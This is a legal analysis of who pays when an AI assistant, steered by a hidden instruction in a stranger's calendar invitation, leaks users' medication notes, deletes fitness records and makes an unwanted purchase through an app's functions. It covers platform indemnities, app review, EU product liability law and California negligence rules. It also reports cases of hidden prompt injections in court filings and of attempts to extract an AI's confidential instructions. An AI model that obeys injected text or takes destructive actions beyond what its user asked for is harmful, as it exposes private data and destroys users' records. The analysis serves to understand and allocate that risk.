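Under Google Play's Developer Distribution Agreement, too, developers have long indemnified Google against third-party claims about their apps, and Google has excluded most kinds of damages. But the agreement is mainly about selling apps through a store, so it applies only loosely to a dispute over Gemini's function calls. The developers Google picked for its private AppFunctions tests may have signed something more specific.

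The store's rules also change often, so an investigator needs the version in force on the day of the attack. The University of Washington's *Apple Developer announcements* page lists Google Play policy announcements on 15 July and 29 October 2026.

### What a model supplier promises

Businesses that use OpenAI's models through its API are covered by OpenAI's *Business Terms* or a later customer agreement, together with its *Service terms* (2026). The service terms describe an indemnity under which a customer can recover losses from OpenAI, but it covers only claims that the model's output infringes someone's intellectual property.

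Even that cover has wide exceptions. It doesn't apply if the customer ignored OpenAI's safety features, or if the claim concerns output combined with other companies' products, as it is in many apps. Beta services have no indemnity. Leaked notes, deleted records and unwanted purchases aren't intellectual property claims, so a customer on these terms would need another clause to recover anything for them.

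A large platform vendor can negotiate better terms. Apple may have done so with Google, but the two companies haven't published their contract. In the example case, the vendor's contract with the model supplier is one of the first documents to request.

| Contract | Who indemnifies whom | For what | Limit on the indemnity | Limit on what the platform or supplier owes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple, developer agreement | Developer indemnifies Apple | Claims about the app, breaches of the agreement, use of Apple's software | None stated | $50 |
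| Google Play, distribution agreement | Developer indemnifies Google | Outsiders' claims about the app, infringement, breaches of law | None stated | Google excludes most damages |
| OpenAI, terms for ChatGPT apps | Developer indemnifies OpenAI | Outsiders' claims relating to the app, breaches of the terms or the law | None stated | $100 |
| OpenAI, standard model supply | OpenAI indemnifies the customer | Claims that output infringes intellectual property, with exceptions | Depends on the customer agreement | Depends on the customer agreement |
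| Apple and Google, negotiated model supply | Not public | Not public | Not public | Not public |

### What app review examines

Apple, Google and OpenAI can all inspect apps before publishing them. Under Apple's agreement, however, developers remain solely responsible for making apps "safe, free of defects in design and operation", even if Apple has tested and approved them. United States courts would have to decide whether reviewing apps could still create a legal duty to users.

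Apple's reviewers examine the submitted app, its description and what its developer declares about data. Developers may not hide features, and they generally have to submit every update, even a bug fix. AppleMagazine reported that the June changes to the review guidelines dealt with children's safety, objectionable content, spam and near-duplicate apps, all of which a reviewer can look for in the app or its listing.

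Two sets of Apple's rules come closer to the example case. Since November 2025, apps have had to disclose when they will share personal data with third parties, explicitly including third-party AI, and get permission first. The fitness app, for example, would need permission if its own code sent medication notes to Anthropic's model. The rule fits a call from Siri much less well, because Siri belongs to the platform. Nor would asking permission to share notes with an AI service protect the user if the service then followed a stranger's instructions.

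Apple also forbids apps from using health data for advertising or storing personal health information in iCloud. Endigest reports that developers must now declare whether their health and fitness apps are regulated medical devices for the apps to appear in the European Economic Area, the United Kingdom or the United States. The declaration helps regulators, but it doesn't show whether an export function accepts any address.

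Google Play has similar rules. Developers must declare an app's health features and data practices, and they must prominently disclose and get consent for any sharing of sensitive data that users wouldn't expect. Google's separate policy on AI-generated content mainly covers offensive or deceptive output.

OpenAI opened submissions for ChatGPT apps in December 2025. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says Developers Can Submit Apps to ChatGPT* (2025), apps had to follow OpenAI's usage policies, suit all audiences and respect other services' terms. OpenAI may review an app at any time but is not obliged to monitor apps.

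### Why approval says little about later attacks

Suppose a reviewer tested the fitness app in March and found that the export and delete functions worked and the description was accurate. In September, a stranger sent the calendar invitation containing the text that caused the harm. That text did not exist when the reviewer approved the app. It arrived through a different app, and the vendor's own assistant carried it into the fitness app.

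If the reviewer had planted a hidden instruction as a test and the assistant had ignored it, that would have shown only that one wording failed against one version of the model. Apple can change its software at any time without notice, and the fitness app's developer doesn't have to resubmit an unchanged app when the model changes. An approved app can therefore stay the same while the model that calls its functions becomes more capable or easier to fool.

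Review could still catch weaknesses built into an app. A reviewer can ask why a delete function has no undo, or why an export function accepts any address, without predicting an attack. A vendor whose platform already rates functions by risk has much of the information needed for these checks. In the example case, they would have been far more useful than another question about advertising.

Apple scans Mac apps sold outside its store for malicious code, but tells developers that nobody should rely on the scan to detect malware.

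### The platforms' case and the developers' reply

The platforms have a decent argument for these terms. The developer wrote the export function, chose to expose it and knew that it handled medical notes, while the vendor may see only a function that sends a file. The developer can also easily add a confirmation step to the function. A vendor that collects $99 a year from a developer can't reasonably insure everything the developer's app might do. If it had to, it would probably admit fewer apps or charge much more. Holding developers liable for careless functions also gives them a reason to take more care.

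Developers can reply that they bear the risk of software they can't examine. Apple generally forbids them to reverse engineer or modify its software, and it has no obligation to provide updates. If the software proves defective, the developer assumes "the entire cost of all necessary servicing, repair or correction", but can't repair software it isn't allowed to modify. Developers also can't realistically bargain over these terms, because Apple can change them at any time and a developer who refuses loses access.

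The platforms' argument is strong for the parts of a function the developer controls, such as which addresses it accepts. It is weak for a risk rating the developer can't see, or for the decision to let the model act on a stranger's invitation. It mostly fails for screen automation, because the developer exposed nothing to the assistant. AppleMagazine concludes that an app's owner remains responsible for features built on Apple's models. That is reasonable for a summary feature inside the app, but it doesn't easily apply to a function call that Siri initiates.

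A fairer indemnity would exclude losses caused by checks that only the platform can change. Apple's and OpenAI's indemnities have no such exclusion. But the platform may recover less than it expects under these terms. Even if a two-person company promises unlimited indemnity, the platform can collect only what the company and its insurer can pay, and it bears the loss if the company goes bankrupt.

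### What these contracts cannot do

A contract between the developer and the vendor can't take away an injured person's claims. Some victims will have agreed to nothing. For example, a mother whose prescriptions appear in a user's medication notes may never have heard of the app. The contract doesn't bind regulators either, so neither company can use an indemnity to avoid answering to the FTC or a data protection authority.

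The users' position differs slightly because they accepted the developer's licence, which says the developer handles claims about the app. A vendor with terms like Apple's would certainly cite that statement, but it concerns the app, and the users' complaint is also about the assistant. European consumer law also protects users, since an unfair standard term doesn't bind a consumer.

Contracts can't remove all liability. The users can still bring a GDPR claim against each responsible controller, even if the controllers have agreed that one of them will pay. EU product liability law forbids companies to exclude their liability to injured people by contract. In California, a company can't use a contract to escape responsibility for its own fraud or deliberate harm. A slow response to a security report is probably neither, so that rule may not help much here.

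A different California rule could matter more to the developer. California courts are reluctant to apply a general indemnity to the protected company's own active negligence unless the wording clearly covers it, an issue the state's Supreme Court discussed in *Rossmoor Sanitation v. Pylon* (1975). Active negligence can include knowing about a danger and letting it continue. Apple mentions negligence when it limits its own liability, but not in the indemnity. A developer facing the same wording would point to that difference and to the five months the vendor had the report.

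The answer could depend on where the users live. Apple requires disputes about apps delivered to users in the EU to be heard in Irish courts under Irish law, and most others to be heard in the courts of northern California. If the fitness app had users inside and outside the EU, two courts could interpret the same indemnity differently.

### The three harms under these terms

In Europe, the 1,200 users in Harm A could claim the whole €120,000 from the vendor in the example case if it is a joint controller. If the vendor uses terms like Apple's, it would then demand that sum plus its legal costs from the developer. It would argue that the claims concern the app and that the developer broke its duty to protect user data by letting a function accept any address.

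The developer would reply that the vendor had rated the export as low-risk and had not shown users a prompt. If the court applied the indemnity in full, the developer would owe the entire loss, and its own claim against the vendor would be worth $50. If the court read the indemnity narrowly, it would have to divide the loss according to each party's responsibility. Under OpenAI's terms, the vendor could also rely on the disclaimer of responsibility for the content of requests.

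The developer has a weaker case for passing the €900 for Harm B to the vendor. Apple tells developers who use its services to keep their own backups, and it excludes liability to them for lost data. The technical evidence also suggests that providing a backup or an undo function was the developer's job. The user can still claim against the vendor, which would then seek to recover the money from the developer.

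For Harm C, the outcome depends on how the €400 was paid. If it was an in-app purchase, Apple's terms for paid apps have long allowed Apple to refund the buyer and recover the price from the developer, who would be giving up money from a sale that should never have happened. If the app used Apple Pay, Apple isn't a party to the payment and takes no responsibility for payment fraud, so the user would have to approach the developer or a bank.

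The same purchase would have been difficult in ChatGPT when app submissions first opened. According to Bloomberg, apps could then send users to an outside checkout only for physical goods, which excluded coaching plans. The developer is solely responsible for outside checkout transactions "initiated by Users". A developer could argue that the attacker initiated this one, though the user's tap on "confirm" makes that argument harder. OpenAI's separate terms for merchants that supply product listings raise its liability cap to $1,000 and again require an indemnity from the merchant.

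OpenAI also tries to make users responsible for transactions that its agents carry out for them. ConductAtlas, which tracks changes to companies' terms, dates this change to 30 September 2026. Payment law may limit how far OpenAI can enforce it against consumers.

The developer may want to settle quickly, perhaps by offering each of the 1,200 users €100. Under terms like Apple's, the developer needs the vendor's written consent to any settlement that binds the vendor or affects its rights. A settlement covering only the developer's own liability might not need consent, but the developer could still have to pay if the users claimed more from the vendor and the vendor invoked the indemnity.

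## Claims under the European Union's product liability law

The user in Harm B, who lost three years of records and faces a €900 bill to restore them, may have a claim that no contract can take away. Under the European Union's product liability law, a manufacturer must pay for certain kinds of harm caused by a defect in its product, even if nobody is shown to have been careless. The current version of the law dates from 1985. From 9 December 2026, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (European Parliament and Council, 2024) replaces it and explicitly covers software.

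### Older software and late governments

The new directive applies to products that a company first supplies or puts into service in the EU after 8 December 2026. The original text read "after 9 December", so neither the old law nor the new one covered products released on 9 December. A correction in May 2026 fixed the error.

Products already on the market stay under the 1985 directive, even if they cause harm years later. This seriously limits claims over software because, as Januschewsky (2026) explains in *Neue Produkthaftung*, lawyers disputed whether software was a product under the old law. The old law also made victims bear the first €500 of property damage, and only the new law allows compensation for lost private data. Someone who lost records in an attack in autumn 2026 would probably get nothing under product liability law and would have to rely on data protection law.

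Most apps and assistants were on the market before 9 December but change every few weeks. They stay under the old law after an ordinary update, but a *substantial modification* brings them under the new one. According to the recitals of the adopted text, the European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), software counts as newly supplied on the day an update substantially modifies it. Recitals are opening explanations that help courts interpret a directive's articles.

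Whether an update is substantial depends first on product safety law. If that law sets no threshold, an update is substantial only if it both changes the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer didn't foresee in its first risk assessment, and creates a new hazard, changes the nature of an existing one or increases the risk.

An update that lets an AI assistant call an app's functions is a good candidate for a substantial modification, which would take the app out of the old law. For example, a model could now operate a fitness app that people previously operated by hand, and could do so after reading a stranger's email. The developer might reply that the app exports and deletes records exactly as before, or that its first risk assessment had anticipated automation. The second argument has the odd result that a developer who saw the danger early has a better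 case for staying under the old law. A new model behind an existing assistant is harder to call a substantial modification, unless it gives the assistant new powers.

A user could also argue that a copy downloaded in January 2027 is a new product, as a kettle made that month would be. The developer would say that the same version had been in the store since summer 2026. The directive doesn't settle whether each download counts as a new product.

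If Apple first launches Siri AI on iPhones and iPads in the EU after 8 December, users will have a strong argument that the new law covers it from the start. Gemini and ChatGPT were already available, so their users would more likely need to point to a substantial modification for the law to apply.

The directive also depends on national laws, and many governments are late. In late summer, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) listed only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania as having finished theirs. Twelve countries had drafts. Seven others, including France and Ireland, had taken first steps but not published a draft, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known public progress.

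Germany has since passed its reform. The government's bill, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (Bundestag, 2026), proposed the first full reform of German product liability law since 1989. Hausding (2026), in *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*, announced the parliamentary vote for 8 October. Januschewsky reports that the bill passed that day and appeared in the official gazette on 27 October, and that Austria still had only a ministry's draft on 4 December. Slovakia and the Netherlands were close to adoption in the summer and may have adopted their laws since.

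In a country that misses the deadline for putting the directive into national law, a user can't enforce it directly against a company. National courts must interpret their existing law in line with the directive as far as they can, and the user might have a claim against the government for being late. Both options protect the user less well than a national statute would, so two users with the same loss of records could get different results in Berlin and Madrid.

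### What counts as a product, and when it is defective

If the new law applies, software is a product whether it runs on a phone or in the cloud, and whether or not the user paid for it. A free fitness app qualifies, and so does ChatGPT. The main exception is free, open-source software that someone develops or supplies outside any business. *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (Nicolas, 2026) describes the same scope for the German law.

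Information is not a product, so the publisher of an e-book isn't liable under these rules for bad advice in it. A vendor might argue that a language model also produces only text. That argument has some merit if a user follows a chatbot's bad advice, but little in Harm B, where ordinary code turned the model's output into a function call that deleted the records. A developer's skill file for Siri AI is harder to classify as information or a product, because it is plain text that does nothing until a model reads it.

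A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts consider all the circumstances, and several of those listed in the directive suit this subject well:

- the foreseeable effect of other products that people will use with it, including through a connection
- any ability to learn or gain new features after release
- safety-relevant cybersecurity requirements
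- the state of the product when it left the manufacturer's control, if that was later than its release.

The effect of other products counts against both companies in the example case. A vendor that connects its assistant to calendars should expect it to read strangers' invitations, and a developer that exposes a delete function should expect the assistant to call it at the wrong time. A manufacturer keeps control of software for as long as it can supply updates, so a court can judge an assistant by what people could expect on the day of the attack.

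The vendor's best defence is that no known model resists every injection, so the public can't reasonably expect one to. But the European Parliament and Council say in the recitals that a manufacturer remains liable if it designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour and that behaviour causes harm. The user doesn't have to win this argument, because it is easier to show that people expect an assistant to ask before it erases three years of records, and ordinary code can make it ask.

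Warnings are a weak defence because, under the directive's recitals, they can't make an otherwise defective product safe, and foreseeable use includes mistakes people make when they aren't concentrating. The advice to supervise Gemini closely would therefore give Google little protection from liability if most people predictably don't follow it.

The case against the app is less clear. Its delete function carried out the command as it would have for a person, but the developer offered no undo, despite published warnings about such attacks. A court could find both products defective, or only the assistant.

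A later fix by either company doesn't by itself make the earlier version defective, even if the vendor adds a confirmation step the day after the attack. The Cyber Resilience Act will give courts a firmer standard, but its main security requirements don't apply until December 2027.

### Who counts as the manufacturer

The manufacturer is whoever develops a product or puts its own name on it. The platform vendor is therefore the manufacturer of its assistant even if another company built the model. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) applies the same rule to any company that sells an AI agent under its own brand. The developer is the manufacturer of the app.

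If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the user can also claim from the importer or from the manufacturer's authorised representative in the EU. This is useful when the manufacturer is a small American developer, provided there is an importer or representative.

A *component* is any item, physical or digital, that forms part of a product or connects with it. A manufacturer is liable for a defective component if it added or connected the component, or if it authorised or consented to someone else doing so. The component's maker is also liable if the component made the whole product defective. So an assistant's vendor may have to pay for defects in an app that counts as a component of the assistant, and an app's developer may have to pay for defects in an assistant that counts as a component of the app.

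The model is clearly a component of the assistant. A component can be any intangible item, so a supplier would probably fail if it argued that the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, are mere information.

The assistant can itself be a component of the phone. The European Parliament and Council list voice assistants among "related services", which are digital services that a product needs to perform one of its functions. Motorola may therefore be liable alongside Google for a defect in Gemini if it sells a phone with Gemini installed.

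When a developer calls a platform model from the app's own code, the model is a component of the app. The developer is then liable to users for the model's defects, including those no developer could repair, like the one RSAC found in Apple's filters. This is harsh on developers, but it lets an injured person claim from the company whose app they used. Apple would also be liable as the component's maker.

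The hardest arrangement to classify is one in which an app exposes functions to the platform's assistant. If the assistant is defective but the app is not, the developer is liable only if the assistant is a component of the app and the developer consented to the connection. Under the recitals, a manufacturer doesn't consent merely by making a connection technically possible, recommending certain brands or failing to prohibit a component.

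A developer on Android could rely on that passage, because any assistant that Android permits can call its app's functions and the developer can't tell which one is calling. A developer that opts a custom action into Siri AI has a weaker argument, because it chose that specific connection. The argument is weaker still if the developer advertises "just ask Siri", since a manufacturer that presents a component as part of its product has consented to it.

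If only the app is defective, the vendor would argue that it runs an open platform and merely makes connections possible. That argument is convincing for a fitness app the user found alone, but less so for the apps Google picked for its private AppFunctions tests or for an app that ChatGPT suggested. The recitals give the example of a smart television presented as including a video app. The television's manufacturer is liable for a defect in the app, even if the user has to download the app from another company's website. A vendor whose advertisements show its assistant ordering dinner through a named app is in much the same position.

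The developer has a stronger position when the assistant uses screen automation, because the developer connected nothing and the assistant therefore isn't a component within the developer's control. Google chose the apps on its list, which looks like consent on Google's part.

The user can often avoid these arguments by suing both companies as manufacturers of two separate products. If both products were defective and contributed to the loss, the companies are *jointly and severally liable*, so the user can recover the full €900 from either.

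### How a user proves the claim

The user must prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. The damage is easy to prove in Harm B, but the vendor holds most of the evidence about the defect.

Once the user has sued and presented enough facts to make the claim plausible, the court must order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. A copy of the invitation and an activity history showing a request for a summary followed by a deletion might be enough. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets. The court may also require the defendant to compile a new document or present technical evidence in an understandable form. That could mean a readable account of how the AI assistant rated the delete function, when it asks for confirmation and what changed after the report five months earlier.

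The directive's rules on producing documents are a large change in some countries. Reed Smith notes that Belgium's government accepts that they go further than the country's existing rules. Defendants can ask for evidence too, so the user should keep the phone's records and the conversation.

A vendor can disclose only what it has. Apple says its private cloud servers retain nothing, and Android deletes its record of function calls after a week. If the law didn't require a vendor to keep the missing record, it can argue that it hasn't failed to disclose anything. The user would then need one of the directive's presumptions. A court presumes that a product was defective in any of these situations:

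- The defendant fails to disclose evidence that the court ordered it to produce.
- The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm. The recitals include a product that lacks logging required by law.
- An obvious malfunction caused the damage during ordinary or foreseeable use.

The recitals give an exploding glass bottle as an example of an obvious malfunction. An assistant that deletes three years of records when asked for a summary is comparable. The vendor would reply that its software worked as designed and that an attacker manipulated it. The user seems to have the better argument, since the assistant is meant to summarise calendars. The presumption of defectiveness helps less in a claim against the app's developer, because the app carried out the command it received.

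The court must also presume a defect or causal link if the claimant shows that it is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. The European Parliament and Council mention machine learning as a source of such complexity and say that a claimant doesn't have to explain how an AI system works. According to Reed Smith, draft laws in Finland and Sweden made this presumption easier to obtain, which may conflict with the directive's ban on stricter or looser national rules.

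The defendant can rebut each of these presumptions. As Nicolas points out, courts still have to decide which software faults justify compensation.

The user has three years to sue from when they knew or should have known about the damage, the defect and who was liable. The right to sue normally expires ten years after the product reached the market, and a substantial modification restarts that period.

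### Defences that fail and defences that may work

If a defective product causes harm, its manufacturer owes the injured person the same amount even if somebody else's act also contributed to the damage. The law's recitals mention a third party who exploits a cybersecurity vulnerability. The vendor can still deny that its assistant was defective, but if it was, the vendor can't reduce what it owes by the attacker's share. Carelessness by the injured person, such as ignoring a security update, can reduce the award.

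A manufacturer can normally avoid liability by proving that the defect probably didn't exist when the product reached the market. For example, a vendor might argue that its assistant was safe by the standards at launch and that attackers later found a way to exploit it. This defence fails if the defect comes from software within the manufacturer's control, or from the lack of an update needed to keep the product safe.

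The five months between the report and the attack matter. The directive doesn't oblige anyone to issue updates, and the user must still prove that the assistant was defective. But once they have, the vendor can't defend itself by arguing that the danger emerged after launch. It might have a stronger defence if it had released a fix that the user never installed, but that defence isn't available if the vendor could have changed the confirmation rule on its own servers.

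A manufacturer may also argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. The test is the most advanced knowledge accessible to anyone, so a company can't rely on its own ignorance. Researchers had demonstrated invitation attacks on Gemini in 2025, and the vendor in the example had a report of its own, so this defence is almost certain to fail. Reed Smith reports that the defence won't be available to manufacturers in Finland.

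The model supplier has a better defence. A component's maker is not liable if it proves that the defect was due to the design of the larger product or to instructions from that product's manufacturer. In the example case, the supplier would argue that every language model sometimes obeys injected text and that the vendor let this one delete records without confirmation. That argument should succeed if the missing confirmation was the defect. It would be much less persuasive if the model had followed a crude instruction that comparable models ignore. The supplier may need the vendor's design documents to prove its case.

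An app developer could try the same defence if a court treated the app as a component of the assistant. The defence would work for a confirmation rule that only the vendor could change, but not for the missing undo, which was part of the app's own design.

No contract can limit or exclude a manufacturer's liability to an injured person, and national law can't cap it. The companies can still agree who bears the cost in the end.

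A small software maker can protect itself by contract when a manufacturer builds its software into a product. If the manufacturer agrees to waive its right of recovery, it can't reclaim from the software maker what it pays an injured person. This applies only if the software maker, counting its partner and linked companies, had fewer than 50 staff and no more than €10 million in annual turnover or assets when it released the component.

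This is unlikely to help the fitness app's developer. It applies only if the app is a component of the assistant and the vendor agreed to the waiver. The platforms' standard terms contain the opposite promise.

### App stores and the hosting exemption

An app store that merely sells the fitness app usually faces little risk of liability under this directive. The Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms, exempts hosting services from liability for illegal content their users upload, as long as they don't know about it or act quickly once they do. An app store fits the description of a host fairly well, because the developer wrote the app and asked the store to distribute it.

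A platform where consumers buy from traders loses the exemption for consumer protection claims if an average consumer would believe that the platform, or a trader under its control, provides the product. EU product liability law uses the same test for app stores. A store that gives this impression must, on request, identify a liable company established in the EU or whoever supplied the store with the app. If it fails to do so within a month, it is liable for the defective app.

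Most app stores show the developer's name on the app's page, so an average consumer probably knows who made the app. ChatGPT's directory is a harder case, because ChatGPT can suggest an app and show the results inside its own conversation. Someone who books a hotel that way may well think OpenAI provided the service. That belief could matter most if the developer is one person outside the EU with no representative there, since OpenAI might have no EU company to identify.

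The hosting exemption doesn't fit an assistant's own actions. After reading the invitation, the assistant generated the command that deleted the records, which nobody had uploaded, and the vendor's software chose the app and ran the function. In a 2011 case about eBay, the Court of Justice limited the exemption to services that stay neutral, and it is hard to call an assistant neutral when it picks an action and carries it out.

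The vendor's strongest argument is that it only stored the hidden text, which a stranger wrote. That may protect its calendar service, which stored the invitation like any other, but it doesn't protect the assistant, which treated the text as an instruction. The same company can therefore be exempt as the calendar's host, mostly exempt as the store offering the fitness app, and fully liable as the assistant's manufacturer.

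### Why only the deleted records qualify

The directive provides compensation only for death and personal injury, damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data. Harm B is in the last category. Welingelichte Kringen's *Wist een software-update je foto's?* (2026) gives the similar example of an app that wipes someone's photo library.

The user can claim the €900 because the recitals include the cost of recovering or restoring data. If the developer had kept a backup and restored the records for free, there would be no financial loss to claim. The user can claim for distress at losing three years of history only if national law compensates for it.

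The law also excludes data used professionally, so a personal trainer who used the same records for work couldn't claim, even if most of the use was private. This is stricter than the rule for physical property, which allows mixed use. In a case like Harm B, the vendor's lawyers will probably ask early on whether the user ever showed the heart-rate charts to a paying client.

For Harm B, the user's best claim is against the vendor for an assistant that deleted private records without a clear confirmation. The claim against the developer is reasonable but less certain, and the model's supplier will probably not be liable. If the user saw and approved a clear prompt before the deletion, the user will have more difficulty showing that the assistant was defective, and the court may reduce the award.

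The leak in Harm A is different because the stranger copied the notes and didn't destroy them. The directive's recitals distinguish leaked data from destroyed data, and a privacy infringement doesn't by itself create liability under the directive, so the 1,200 users must rely mainly on data protection law. A user might still have a product liability claim if the leak caused a medically recognised psychological illness, since that counts as personal injury. Ordinary worry or embarrassment wouldn't be enough.

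The €400 charge in Harm C falls outside the directive because it is pure economic loss, meaning money lost without any injury, damaged property or destroyed data. ActuIA makes the same distinction in discussing JPMorgan, which leaves customers to bear the losses its AI agent causes. The directive requires damage to property, and a payment to the wrong party doesn't damage anything, even if money counts as property. The user will have to claim under payment law, contract law or national negligence rules instead.

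The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI systems, gives injured people no claim for damages. The European Commission withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) describes renewed calls for AI liability rules, but *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that EU lawmakers are split over bringing them back.

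## Claims in United States courts

In the United States, a person harmed by AI has to build a claim mostly from older state law on negligence and defective products, because the country has no general law on compensation for such harm. A user in California can't rely on anything like the EU's new directive either. In this section, the users and companies in the example case are all in California, and the sums are still in euros.

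As of December 2026, no US court appears to have decided whether a platform vendor or an app developer must compensate a user harmed by injected instructions. Courts have dealt mainly with the people who write such instructions. SC Media's *Man banned from electronic filing after hiding AI prompt injection* (2026) reports that in August a US judge revoked the electronic filing privileges of a litigant who had hidden commands in tiny white type, hoping that any AI reading the document would side with him. Bush and Gray's *Prompt Injection Hacking* reports that a Brazilian court had already fined two lawyers about $16,500 for a similar trick. It also describes *OpenEvidence v. Doximity*, in which a medical information company accused a rival of using crafted questions to extract its AI's confidential instructions. That case is on hold for mediation.

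None of this helps the 1,200 users, who can't find their attacker. Mondaq's *Prompt Injection Social Engineering Attacks on AI* says it is unclear whether a company that fails to test for these attacks would face a claim for negligence, product liability or something new. Wilk Auslander's *AI and the Law Series overview* describes the case law on autonomous AI as sparse but developing quickly.

### Whether the companies should have foreseen the attack

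In a negligence claim, the user must show that a company had a duty to take reasonable care towards them, failed to do so and thereby caused a loss the law recognises. Och, a lawyer at Hogan Lovells, thinks negligence appeals to claimants because it is flexible and available in virtually any court.

Under California law, everyone must take ordinary care not to injure others, but courts usually require a special relationship before they make a company protect people from someone else's crime. The vendor would argue that an attacker hurt the users and that it merely failed to prevent the harm. The users have a good counterargument, because the vendor's own assistant sent out the notes. The developer is a little closer to a bystander, but its function carried out the export.

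Both companies would also argue that the attacker's crime broke the chain of causation. A crime can break the chain if nobody could have expected it, but it generally doesn't if the risk of that crime is what made the company's conduct careless.

The California Supreme Court applied this principle in *Bigbee v. Pacific Telephone* (1983). An allegedly drunk driver had hit a man in a phone booth beside a busy road, and the man said the booth's door had jammed when he tried to get out. The court held that the driver's misconduct didn't automatically excuse the companies responsible for the booth. A jury could find that the companies should have expected a car to leave the road, since another car had hit a booth in the same place 20 months earlier. The vendor in the example case had a similar warning, a report of this kind of attack five months earlier.

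Language models complicate the argument, because nobody can predict exactly what a model will do with a given text. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) discusses the view that foreseeing the general kind of failure is enough. Yao accepts that this can establish a duty of care but says it doesn't settle how to divide fault among several parties. In the example case, the users can argue that the specific danger was foreseeable, because the invitation attacks on Gemini and the warnings from Apple and Google involved almost exactly that danger.

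The companies' conduct is harder to judge. Since no model resists every injection, Bush and Gray advise companies to assume that some attacks will succeed and to limit what the AI can then do. If a court adopted that standard, it could well find the vendor careless for letting the model send out medical notes without asking, and the developer careless for accepting any address. It wouldn't find the vendor careless merely because the model followed the instructions in the invitation.

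### Whether financial loss and leaked data count as damage

In California, a careless company generally doesn't have to pay in negligence for purely financial losses. In the *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), businesses lost customers when a gas leak drove thousands of people out of their neighbourhood. The California Supreme Court refused them compensation because they had suffered no injury or property damage. The court allows exceptions for some special relationships, but in 2022 it held that negligence law generally doesn't cover financial losses arising from a contract between the two sides.

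These rules probably defeat a negligence claim for the €400 coaching plan in Harm C. The user lost only money and had contracts with both companies, so contract and payment law are more promising.

Harm B is a closer case. The user would say that deleting three years of records damaged their property and that the €900 is the cost of repairing it. The companies would cite *Ward General v. Employers Fire* (2003), in which a California appeals court held that losing a database wasn't a "direct physical loss". That case was about an insurance policy, so it doesn't settle what counts as property in negligence, but a judge could reject the claim on similar reasoning.

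For Harm A, claimants in federal court must first show a concrete injury. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), a credit agency had wrongly flagged 8,185 people as possible terrorists or criminals. The US Supreme Court let 1,853 of them sue over their reports because the agency had sent those reports to other businesses. The other 6,332 couldn't, because the false information had stayed in the agency's files. The 1,200 users resemble the first group, since a stranger received their notes.

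Users who are allowed to sue must then show damage under state law, which can be harder. After a thief stole a laptop containing Starbucks employees' data, a federal appeals court held in 2010 that the employees could sue but rejected their negligence claims under Washington law for lack of actual loss. Some federal judges in California have been more generous. In *In re Solara*, a 2020 case about a medical supplier, the court treated time spent dealing with a leak as more than a purely financial loss. A user whose only harm is distress that a stranger has their medication list still has a weak negligence claim.

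Two California statutes offer a way around this problem. The Confidentiality of Medical Information Act lets a patient claim $1,000 for a negligent release of medical information without proving actual damage. It covers companies whose apps are designed to hold medical information so that people can manage it. The act probably covers the fitness app's developer because of the app's medication notes, so the 1,200 users could together claim $1.2 million, roughly ten times the European estimate.

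The main difficulty for users is proving that somebody looked at the notes. In *Sutter Health v. Superior Court* (2014), a thief took a computer containing about four million patients' records, and the potential award was about $4 billion. The appeals court ended the case because the plaintiffs had not alleged that an unauthorised person viewed the records. In Harm A, the attacker asked for the notes, so it is much easier to infer that he read them, but the users may never find him to confirm it.

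This act applies far more clearly to the developer than to the vendor, because the vendor's assistant isn't designed to store medical information. A small developer could therefore owe more than $1 million for a leak that the vendor was better placed to prevent.

The California Consumer Privacy Act allows damages of $107 to $799 per person if inadequate security exposes certain unencrypted data, including medical information linked to a name. For 1,200 users, that would be about $128,000 to $959,000. The act applies mainly to companies with more than about $26.6 million in annual revenue or with data on very many people, so a small developer may be exempt. The vendor would be large enough to be covered, but could argue that the notes leaked from the developer's records, not its own.

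### Whether the assistant or the model was defective

California also makes manufacturers liable for defective products even if they took care. Under *Barker v. Lull* (1978), a claimant can prove a design defect by showing that the product performed less safely than an ordinary user would expect. Alternatively, the claimant can show that the design caused the injury, and the manufacturer must then prove that the design's benefits outweighed its risks.

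Either legal test could count against the vendor of an assistant that deletes records when someone asks about their week. The vendor would struggle to justify not asking for confirmation, because confirming a large deletion takes users a few seconds. Bloomberg Government's *Trump’s Order Can’t Stop Courts from Shaping AI Accountability* advises AI companies to keep records of their safety tests, which can be a crucial defence. Here, those records could also hurt the vendor if they showed that the assistant often acted on strangers' instructions.

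But this kind of liability generally covers injury and damage to property other than the product itself, so the leaked notes and the unwanted purchase don't fit. Harm B might fit, and a claim for it is easier to make against the vendor than against the developer, who could argue that records stored in the app were part of the app. American courts also disagree about whether software counts as a product.

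*Garcia v. Character Technologies* is the best-known case on whether a chatbot app counts as a product. Megan Garcia sued in Florida after her 14-year-old son killed himself following months of conversations on Character.AI, a companion app. In May 2025, federal judge Anne Conway let most of the claims continue. She treated the app as a product for claims about its design, such as the lack of age checks, but not for claims about ideas the chatbot expressed. She also declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as speech protected by the First Amendment.

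Garcia had also sued Google, although the app belonged to another company, and that claim raised the component supplier rule. Under this rule, a company that supplies a part isn't normally liable for the finished product merely because it knew how another company would use the part. The supplier can be liable if the part itself was defective, or if the supplier substantially participated in integrating the part and the integration made the product defective.

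Garcia alleged that Google employees built the original model before leaving to found Character Technologies, and that Google later supplied computing infrastructure. Conway found it plausible that Google substantially participated in integrating its models into the app. She also let Garcia argue that Google knowingly helped Character Technologies do wrong. Yao notes that a related Texas case also named Google as a technology provider.

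In January 2026 the parties told the Florida court that they had agreed to settle on undisclosed terms. No jury weighed the evidence about Google, and no appeals court reviewed Conway's reasoning. Her ruling shows that a claim against a model supplier can survive an early attempt to dismiss it, which puts pressure on a supplier to settle. However, the ruling doesn't bind judges in California.

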